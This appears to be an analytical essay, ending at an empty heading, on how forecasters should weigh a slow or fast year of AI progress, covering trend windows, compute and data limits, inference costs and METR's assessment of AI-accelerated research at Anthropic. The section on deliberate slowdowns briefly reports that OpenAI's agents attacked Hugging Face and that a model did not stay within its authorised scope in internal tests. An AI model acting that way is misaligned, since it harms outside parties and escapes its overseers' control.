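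Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes a stronger objection. If someone knows a process is under way but not how old it is, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once they learn its age, that chance depends on what they already believed about how long such processes last. Gott's formula follows only if they had no idea of the relevant time scale.

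Caves backed this up by offering Gott a bet on pet dogs. For each of six dogs more than ten years old, Caves would bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its current age. The formula gave every dog an even chance of doing so, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000, but he declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

Forecasters of AI progress know roughly how long data centres take to build and how quickly spending has grown, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods. Alexander accepts this and says that understanding the process is better than using Lindy's law, which is meant for people who don't trust the detailed models.

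Lindy's law is a reason to doubt anyone who announces a plateau without explaining what would cause it. But under the same law, a seven-year-old trend has only an even chance of lasting another seven years, so it doesn't justify much confidence in extending the trendline well into the 2030s.

### How much weight should old data get?

The random-walk forecast of 14.8 weights all eleven years equally, which is sensible if the underlying rate has been constant. If the rate changed recently, the older years reflect the previous rate, and dropping them may seem like the obvious choice.

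Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that even after a trend has changed, it can be better to keep some data from before the change. The older data pull the estimate towards the old rate, but they also reduce the effect of noise. With only a year or two of new data, the reduction in noise can easily outweigh the bias.

For example, suppose that a forecaster somehow knows the growth rate changed at the start of year 11, but not in which direction. Changes of this kind have a typical size, and yearly shocks are 0.48 as they were for transistors. The best estimate of the new slope is then a weighted average of the old rate, 1.0, and the one new gain, 0.2:

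| Typical size of a change in the rate | Weight on the ten old years | Estimated slope | Level in year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 91% | 0.93 | 14.8 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 0.83 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.57 | 13.0 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 0.41 | 12.2 |

Even when changes in the growth rate are typically half as large as the old rate, a forecaster who is certain that a change occurred should give the ten old years nearly half the weight, and one who is unsure should give them more.

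Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, work out the best weights for two kinds of change. If the rate shifts rarely but by large amounts, all observations in the same period between shifts should get the same weight, and each period should get a different one. If the rate changes slightly all the time, weights should shrink steadily with age. In the invented series, giving each year 80% of the weight of the year after it produces a slope of 0.83 and a forecast of 14.3.

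In practice, forecasters don't know which kind of change they face or when it happened. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that nobody seems to have a fully satisfactory procedure for choosing the weights. One compromise is to fit a trend to each of several records of different lengths and average the forecasts. If every earlier gain was 1.0, the last three, five and eleven years give forecasts of 13.9, 14.4 and 14.8, which average 14.4.

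Evidence from technology costs favours long records. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts were better when based on longer windows of past data. The result was much the same when they extended the windows to 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had enough data for that test.

For AI, the choice of starting year for the trend can matter more than the slow year. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. If it doubles only once next year, both forecasts drop, but by different amounts. The trend since 2019 implied 1.9 doublings and rests on seven earlier years, so by the random-walk formula, its forecast for five years after the slow year drops by 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6. The trend since 2023 implied 2.8 doublings and rests on only about three earlier years, so its forecast drops by four doublings, or a factor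 of 16.

A forecaster who switches to the faster line after a good run should therefore be ready to cut the forecast much more after a bad year. It would be inconsistent to raise the forecast based on the last three years and then cite the stability of the whole record when the next year is slow.

### The case for a larger revision, and for a smaller one

The best argument for reacting strongly to one slow year is that AI's growth rate has already changed at least once. If new training methods nearly doubled the pace in 2024, exhausting those methods could halve it. Data from 2019 to 2023 may be a poor guide to how the current methods will fare. Technologies with long cost records are also mostly ones that succeeded, so a starting probability of a lasting slowdown based on them may be too low.

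But if growth rates change often, a slow spell is also less likely to last, so someone who expects frequent changes can't assume that the latest rate will continue for five years. Suppose the invented series has entered a slow period, and each year there is a one in three chance that the old rate returns for good. The expected level in year 16 is then 13.8, much closer to the random walk's 14.8 than to the permanent slowdown's 11.2.

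The case for a smaller revision is that a slow year can easily appear when nothing has changed. Release dates add noise unrelated to the pace of research, as happened in the year after GPT-4. If timing raises the typical yearly shock in the invented series from 0.48 to 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.9, and the chance of a plateau after a slow year falls from 31% to 18%. A forecaster can reduce the effect of release timing by comparing several windows or by fitting all the models released in the period.

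Slowdowns attract attention, so a year may be under discussion only because it was slow. With shocks of 0.48, a gain of 0.2 or less has only about a 5% chance in any one year of an unbroken trend, but the chance of at least one such year in ten is 39%. Someone who follows five independent measures has a 22% chance each year of seeing at least one that slow. AI measures tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but still high enough to matter. A reader who hears only about the benchmark that stalled will overestimate how surprising the stall was. Choosing the measure and the dates before the year starts avoids this.

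When a slow year has no known cause, the arguments for a smaller revision seem stronger. A forecaster who gave a plateau a 10% chance could reasonably raise it to between 15% and 30%. Raising it from 10% to above 50% would take a likelihood ratio of more than 9. That requires yearly shocks below about 0.38 of the average gain, and none of the five technologies above improved that steadily.

Forecasters should still lower the central forecast at once by the year's shortfall, plus whatever the slope formula adds. While they wait for proof of a trend break, they have reason not to extend the slow rate, but they shouldn't keep the old dates. Caves thinks watching how a process develops usually helps more than refining a starting probability. For a slow year in AI, that means finding out what slowed.

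## Which causes of a slowdown deserve more weight than the slow year itself?

A forecaster who finds out what slowed can revise a forecast without waiting for a statistical test. On Ho and colleagues' estimates, growth in compute adds about 6 points a year to the Epoch index, and better algorithms add about 7. Suppose the logarithmic growth of compute halves for a year, so the index gains 10 points instead of 13. How far to cut a forecast for five years later depends on what the forecaster knows about compute:

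| What the forecaster knows | Change in the five-year forecast |
|---|---|
| Compute growth has already recovered | −3 points |
| Nothing about the cause | −5 points |
| Compute growth will stay halved | −18 points |

The forecasters in all three rows have seen the same slow year. The middle row applies the random-walk formula to a record of seven yearly gains. In the last row, the forecast loses 3 points in the slow year and in each of the next five, for a total of 18 points, or about 17 months of progress at the old rate.

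A cause can be known before the slow year. If a developer cancels a data centre, its models may not show the effect for a year or two. But people offer many explanations after a disappointing year, and one that merely sounds plausible adds little evidence. A cause justifies a large revision if someone can measure it separately from model performance and there is good reason to think it will last.

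### How long can compute keep multiplying?

The fivefold annual growth in training compute has several components, and some will run out sooner than others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year on these machines, developers must have found another factor of two elsewhere, for example by running the machines for longer. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different systems and dates. Run length can't keep doubling every year for long, since a 90-day run would last about two years after three doublings.

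The cost and power needs of these supercomputers doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Five more doublings would bring the cost to $224 billion and the power to 9.6 gigawatts in 2030. The researchers project hundreds of billions of dollars and 9 gigawatts, according to a summary that Human Progress reproduces.

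Wiblin expects resource limits to slow AI's growth between 2028 and 2032. Until then, the AI industry can grow by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. At current growth rates, it would be using a huge share of all three by 2032, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. Further growth would then depend mostly on building new chip factories and making chips more efficient, which is slower.

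Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect a slowdown sooner. Investors who are unsure of their returns will probably spend in stages, waiting to see how each generation of products sells. Larger projects also take longer to build. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase in compute takes 17 months. If each further tenfold step took six months longer than the one before (a figure invented for illustration), the trendline would bend as annual growth fell to 3.3-fold and then to 2.6-fold.

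There is some evidence for both pressures. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an expert panel's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way". It also reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so local votes may do more to delay the expansion than to stop it.

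The latest measurements don't show a slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026, slightly faster than the supercomputers' long-run rate. Continued growth until about 2028 therefore seems a reasonable central assumption, but the years after that are much more uncertain. Growth this fast is unusual. An older Epoch analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, compared with twofold for mobile phone adoption at its peak and 3.3-fold for genome sequencing.

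### Data and algorithms

Training data doesn't have to grow as fast as compute. If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, both grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data then has to grow about 2.2-fold a year.

Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* describes projections from Stanford's AI Index that developers could run out of high-quality human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. With demand growing 2.2-fold a year, developers would need more than 100 times as much text in 2032 as in 2026. A forecaster shouldn't treat 2026 as the date when progress will stop.

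Newer model designs may bring the date forward. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They can reach a given quality with less compute, but need more data to train efficiently. At 97% sparsity, where only one parameter in 32 is active, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about six times that of an ordinary model. The same compute then requires about 2.4 (√6) times as many tokens, equal to 13 months of growth in demand.

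Developers can replace some of the missing text with synthetic data, which models generate. Reinforcement learning also lets models produce their own training data. A shortage of human text would therefore hurt pre-training most, and its effect on the index would depend on how much models can learn from these substitutes.

Progress in algorithmic efficiency has no equivalent of a power limit or a finite stock of text, so nobody can say when it will end. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective training compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Because the normal rate is so uncertain, it would be very hard to tell whether a year with few new ideas was unusual. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow algorithmic progress.

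### What would slower compute growth do to time horizons?

Whitfill and colleagues turned a compute forecast into a forecast of METR's time horizons. They estimated how much compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, then extended the series using the company's own spending projections to 2030. On that path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Their model slows the growth of time horizons in the same proportion:

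| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if returns from compute also fall | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

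The last row comes from a robustness check that extrapolates the slight levelling-off among the largest Llama and Qwen models. That levelling-off is weak evidence for a five-year difference, but the check shows how much worse a compute slowdown would be if returns were also falling.

The main results assume that compute is the only input to algorithmic research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This estimate assumes that researchers and compute can partly replace each other.

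The model's calendar dates quickly became outdated. METR's trendline for models since 2023 reaches a time horizon of one work-month in September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone. The model also assumes that time horizons and compute had each grown at a constant rate. But horizon growth sped up after 2024 with no matching jump in Epoch AI's compute trend, which suggests that the link between horizons and compute is looser than the model assumes. The method is still useful for estimating how a slowdown that begins on a known date would affect later milestones.

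### Gains that can happen only once

Part of the speed-up came from moving compute to new uses. Suppose that reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a developer's training compute and grows 25-fold a year, while total compute grows fivefold. The developer stops increasing the share when it reaches half:

| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share of total | Growth over the year before |
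|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 5% | 25-fold |
| 2 | 25 | 6.25 | 25% | 25-fold |
| 3 | 125 | 62.5 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 4 | 625 | 312.5 | 50% | 5-fold |

In year 4, reinforcement learning compute grows only as fast as total compute. Its growth rate on a log scale has halved, so progress slows even if a given multiplication of compute still brings the same improvement. A forecaster who knew reinforcement learning's share of total compute in year 2 could have predicted the slowdown before it appeared in any benchmark.

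Longer reasoning at run time has a similar limit, since each further multiplication of its length takes more chips for every user. The limit seems less strict than growth in chips alone would imply. According to Epoch AI, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, presumably because running them became more efficient. But more people are using agents too, so the average task can't get all the extra capacity.

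This reasoning lay behind the early-2026 forecast that METR's time horizons would return to their seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. The forecast assumed that reinforcement learning compute could keep growing so fast for about another year at most. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of his essays, Ord expected a later slowdown, with only slight slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that reinforcement learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and that developers could then afford another tenfold increase.

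So far, there is little evidence of a slowdown in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives about 9 hours by May 2026, while doubling every three and a half months gives about 16. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that May was at least 16 hours. This favours the faster pace, but only weakly, because the uncertainty in a single such estimate can cover both figures. The best score on the Epoch index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. Ord's forecast for 2027 has not yet been tested.

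*Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning may only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, such as once in 400 attempts. Further gains would then depend on better pre-training, so a shortage of pre-training data would eventually hold back reinforcement learning too. Success on new kinds of problems that the pre-trained model never solved would be evidence against this.

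### What do the gains cost?

Ord's case for a slowdown is mainly about cost. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he reports that reasoning training raised scores on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, by 6 percentage points when the model reasoned at the same length as before. Letting it reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain, and users had to pay for it with every question.

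More training is an expensive alternative to more reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning usually takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows fivefold a year, that increase takes almost six years. The 100-fold increase that Ord thinks developers can still afford would match only about a tenfold increase in reasoning.

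Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning is often more efficient for problems a model can solve at all, but replies that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly. If it falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a thirtyfold extra cost is offset in about a year and a half to two years. Epoch AI also considers the data behind Ord's training estimate thin, and thinks developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3.

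Falling prices are a good answer to the claim that users will be stuck with the cost, but a less complete answer about the pace of progress. They make last year's performance cheap, but a developer who wants another gain of the same size from longer reasoning still has to multiply the amount of reasoning again. Cheaper computation lets the developer do this each year at constant cost, but only by as much as efficiency improves.

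Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to the way Ord counts costs. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour one, while an AI agent does them for $5 and $50. The agent's cost rises tenfold but stays at 5% of the person's price, so Redwood counts this as the agent doing a larger task. Redwood would call it inference scaling if the agent's cost rose as a share of the human cost, for example if the longer task took $500 of computing.

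Ord had found moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs were rising exponentially, but Redwood Research found no increase in cost relative to humans at the 50% time horizon across successive frontier models. When Redwood limited an agent's spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

The spending cap makes this the most direct test of Ord's argument. If rapidly rising costs had driven the trend, the cap should have slowed it sharply. Redwood's comparison of costs on short and long tasks is less convincing because it includes only tasks that the models completed, which leaves out expensive failures. All the results come from METR's software tasks, and Ord notes that reinforcement learning helps mostly with work that computers can check. His explanation may still hold for the early mathematics results, but it doesn't seem to explain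 the recent trend in time horizons.

### GPT-5 and the compute that OpenAI didn't use

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the index. Someone who didn't know about the fall in compute could easily have concluded that returns from scaling had halved.

Training compute growing fivefold a year would have risen about 49-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that it rose only about threefold. Using Ho and colleagues' rates for compute and algorithms, the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions:

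| Assumed growth in compute | Expected gain from compute | Expected gain from algorithms | Expected total | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49-fold | 15 points | 17 points | 32 points | 24 points |
| Threefold | 4 points | 17 points | 21 points | 24 points |

In the first row, GPT-5 falls 8 points short of expectations, and a forecaster who attributes the whole shortfall to compute would halve their estimate of the returns to compute. In the second, GPT-5 scores 3 points higher than expected, although the contribution from algorithms is too uncertain to draw much from that difference. The example shows why forecasters need an estimate of the input before they judge the returns.

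OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could do a larger pre-training run. Ord uses that run as evidence that developers have enough compute to expand reinforcement learning again. A developer can reasonably postpone the next large pre-training run when reinforcement learning on a smaller model offers more improvement for the money. The developer can still pursue the gain from pre-training later, although the returns might be poor.

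Research compute provides a similar reserve. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments take most of the rest. A company whose total stopped growing could still increase its training compute for a while by cutting experiments, though it would probably find fewer new algorithms. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the reserve would last less than 17 months.

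### Has scaling reached its limits before?

Researchers have warned about the limits of scaling for years. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* that the growth in training compute couldn't last long. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model from 2012, which works out to average growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates average growth since 2020 at fivefold a year. By that measure, growth had barely slowed almost five years after the paper.

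Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, returned to the subject in a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It estimated how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as developers spent more on computing:

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

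The pass rate shows sharply diminishing returns, as described in the brief, but the failure column looks steadier. From $100 million onwards, each tenfold increase in spending removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, much as a scaling law would predict. Whether that reduction is worth the money depends on how much a failure costs.

Record pass rates had already exceeded these figures by the time CSET published them, because people had found better ways to use existing models. CSET was right that ingenuity can beat a much larger budget, but it was less accurate about the compute trend. In December 2023 it saw signs that growth in the largest training runs was slowing, yet the long-run rate has held up since. The brief also came out during the flat year after GPT-4, when the index seemed to support the same conclusion.

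Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) made a broader assessment on 10 November 2026. Its 12-member panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running short of new high-quality data, and that compute for frontier models had become too expensive. Constantin's headline describes scaling as "running out of road".

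However, the panel did not forecast a plateau in AI. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main findings. The first is that constraints on data and compute are moving the frontier towards reasoning and run-time compute. The last is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did. Constantin says the panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

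Wiblin replies to pessimists that developers have repeatedly found a new method to scale. This is a good reason not to treat one exhausted method as the end of progress. It is a weaker reply to limits on chips, power and money, because the next method will probably need them too. Reasoning models, for example, got around weak returns from pre-training but increased the demand for compute at run time. A shortage of compute is therefore a stronger reason to revise a forecast than disappointing results from one way of using compute.

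The earlier false alarms should still make forecasters cautious about dates, because a real physical or financial limit can arrive years later than expected. They can reasonably give a compute slowdown around 2030 a substantial probability, and move that date earlier only if chip orders, construction or spending start to fall behind.

### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, laboratories also slowed some of their work for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

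OpenAI went further in September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are weak evidence about the returns from scaling. OpenAI stopped because it couldn't adequately control what its models did, not because training no longer improved them. If the pauses indicate anything about returns, they suggest continued gains.

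A short pause should also have a small effect on a forecast. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point on the Epoch index, and three months is 3.5 points. The effect on a chart can be larger if a pause pushes a major release past the end of the year, or smaller if another company sets the next record. A model that a company has trained but not released doesn't appear in the frontier series, so the chart may understate what developers can already build.

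An open-ended pause is harder to forecast than a two-week one, and repeated pauses could change the trend. If new models needed three extra months of safety work every year, and developers couldn't do it alongside training, progress would be about a quarter slower for as long as that continued. The forecast would then depend on how quickly developers could make their safeguards work and whether governments required them, and a scaling law can't predict either.

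## Should one fast year be weighed in the same way?

In the same months of 2026 that AI laboratories paused some of their training, evaluators from METR were reviewing Anthropic's internal records. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Forecasters should be as cautious about extending a speed-up like this far into the future as they are about extending a slow year, unless its cause gives a reason to expect more of it.

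### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the work but did not pay it.

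The records covered models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw their scores but didn't ask to run the models itself.

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. Most of METR's team also drew on other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure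 nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit about equally well. The forum post *General capability* explains why such an index is so sensitive. As with IQ, the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model, so going from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. An index can therefore bend upward because of how analysts built it. Since a ratio of 1.1 would barely count as an acceleration, the published scores are much better evidence that progress sped up than that its pace doubled.

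### Why METR credits AI assistance

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compute contributes about 0.27 units a year and algorithms about 0.30. If the total rate rises 1.9-fold while compute's contribution stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to rise to about 0.81 units a year, roughly 2.7 times its old rate. These figures are averages for the whole field, so they only illustrate Anthropic's case. But METR had also considered a large acceleration surprising because, without faster growth in compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

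AI assistance, hiring and a run of good ideas are all possible causes of the speed-up. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would account for 80% of the increase, or 40% of current progress. Without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace.

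The interviews partly supported both explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a speedup in one person's work doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company.

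Other estimates also shrink when they move from one person's speed to overall progress. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them 3 times as fast at the median but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR had reasons to doubt even that. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup in overall progress at only about 1.2 times, because engineering is just part of research labour, labour is just one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are just one part of progress.

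A simple formula shows how a twelvefold gain at a desk could fit with a doubling for the company. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

*1 / (1 − f + f/k)*

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

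The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If AI speeds up half of the work, doubling that speedup from 6 times to 12 times barely matters, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next. Increasing the share of the work that AI speeds up from half to four-fifths matters far more.

### What outsiders can't check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public and cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued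 that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

METR's judgment still deserves weight. It took no payment, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed. But outsiders can't check whether a second team would interpret the hidden evidence the same way, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

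A related dispute is whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a safety rule that takes effect at a doubling should specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a company has reached it.

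### A faster company in a steady field

Epoch AI's index of released models shows no comparable change. GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months later, scores 166 or 167 depending on the edition, a rise of 15 or 16 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-5, the best score rose by 16 points a year. Claude 3 Opus was somewhat below the trendline, and adjusting for that lowers the earlier rate to about 14.

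| Models compared | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's, as the Haiku 5.5 system card estimated | 1.7 |
| All developers', in METR's analysis | 1.4 |
| Best released model from any developer, on Epoch AI's index | about 1 |

The rows use different tests and dates, so the gaps between them don't measure each cause exactly, but they suggest that unreleased models are only part of the explanation. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the system card's because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't yet launched. Including them adds 0.2, which accounts for only a small part of the difference between 1.9 and 1.

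Unreleased models could hide more than that if companies have started holding them back for longer. Suppose the best internal models improve by 27 points a year (1.9 times 14) while the delay before release grows from two months to six. Over that year, released models would then gain only eight months' worth of internal progress, or 18 points, and the public index would look almost normal. A constant delay would make the acceleration appear later but wouldn't change its size.

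The choice of company probably matters more. Suppose the best models in the field gain 14 points a year throughout, while one company gains 10 a year for the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. It falls about 6 points behind. If it catches up in the following year, it gains 20 points, twice its earlier pace, although the field hasn't sped up.

Anthropic's record looks somewhat like this. It had the top model on the Epoch index in early and mid-2024, OpenAI and Google led during much of 2025, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was within 2 points of Astra. METR acknowledges that it may overestimate the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. It also suggests that the figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, Anthropic may have been better all along than its scores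 indicated.

The mix of tests can also favour one company. Fable 5.1 beats Astra on software, so an index with more software tests would show Anthropic catching up sooner.

A single fast-growing company can speed up the growth of an industry's total revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. If Anthropic's growth slows, as growth does at most companies that get large, the acceleration in the total could disappear.

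For now, forecasters have little reason to leave the trendline of about 14 points a year for the best public model, but they have a good reason to go higher for what Anthropic will have internally.

### Choosing the break after seeing the scores

Earlier estimates of the speed-up around Claude Mythos Preview ran from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where the analysis placed the break. An invented series shows how the same scores can produce such a range. A company releases a model every two months, and each gains 2 points. After a year of this, the next model gains 6. The table draws a straight line from the break to the latest model and divides its slope by the old pace:

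| Break placed at | Just after the jump | One release later, old pace returns | One release later, fast pace continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Month 8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Month 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Month 12 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

An analyst who puts the break right before the jump gets the largest speed-up, and the jump makes that date look like a natural place for it. The flat year after GPT-4 raised the same problem, because a break placed right before it gives the largest slowdown.

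The last two columns also show how later models help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change. If the jump was a one-off, every estimate falls as soon as the next ordinary model is added, but if the fast pace has continued, the estimates hold steady or rise. Anthropic's estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when newer models were added, which is evidence for a lasting change. Brinsa describes METR's view in the same terms. But METR began its work in August 2026, when most of the scores on either side of October 2025 already existed, so only the newest models come close to a test on fresh data.

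Another check is to use a test that played no part in finding the break. Microsoft ran Mythos Preview on CTI-REALM-50, a cybersecurity benchmark on which models still have a lot of room to improve. According to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*, it scored almost exactly what the trendline predicted. One cybersecurity test can't settle a question about general capability, but someone who knew only about the 4.28 would have expected a score far above the line.

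Picking the company after the fact has the same effect as picking the date. If each of four developers had a 10% chance of an equally fast year by luck, the chance that at least one would have one is 34%. Anthropic also wasn't chosen at random. McCandlish says the company started the process with METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

### Shorter horizons on real work

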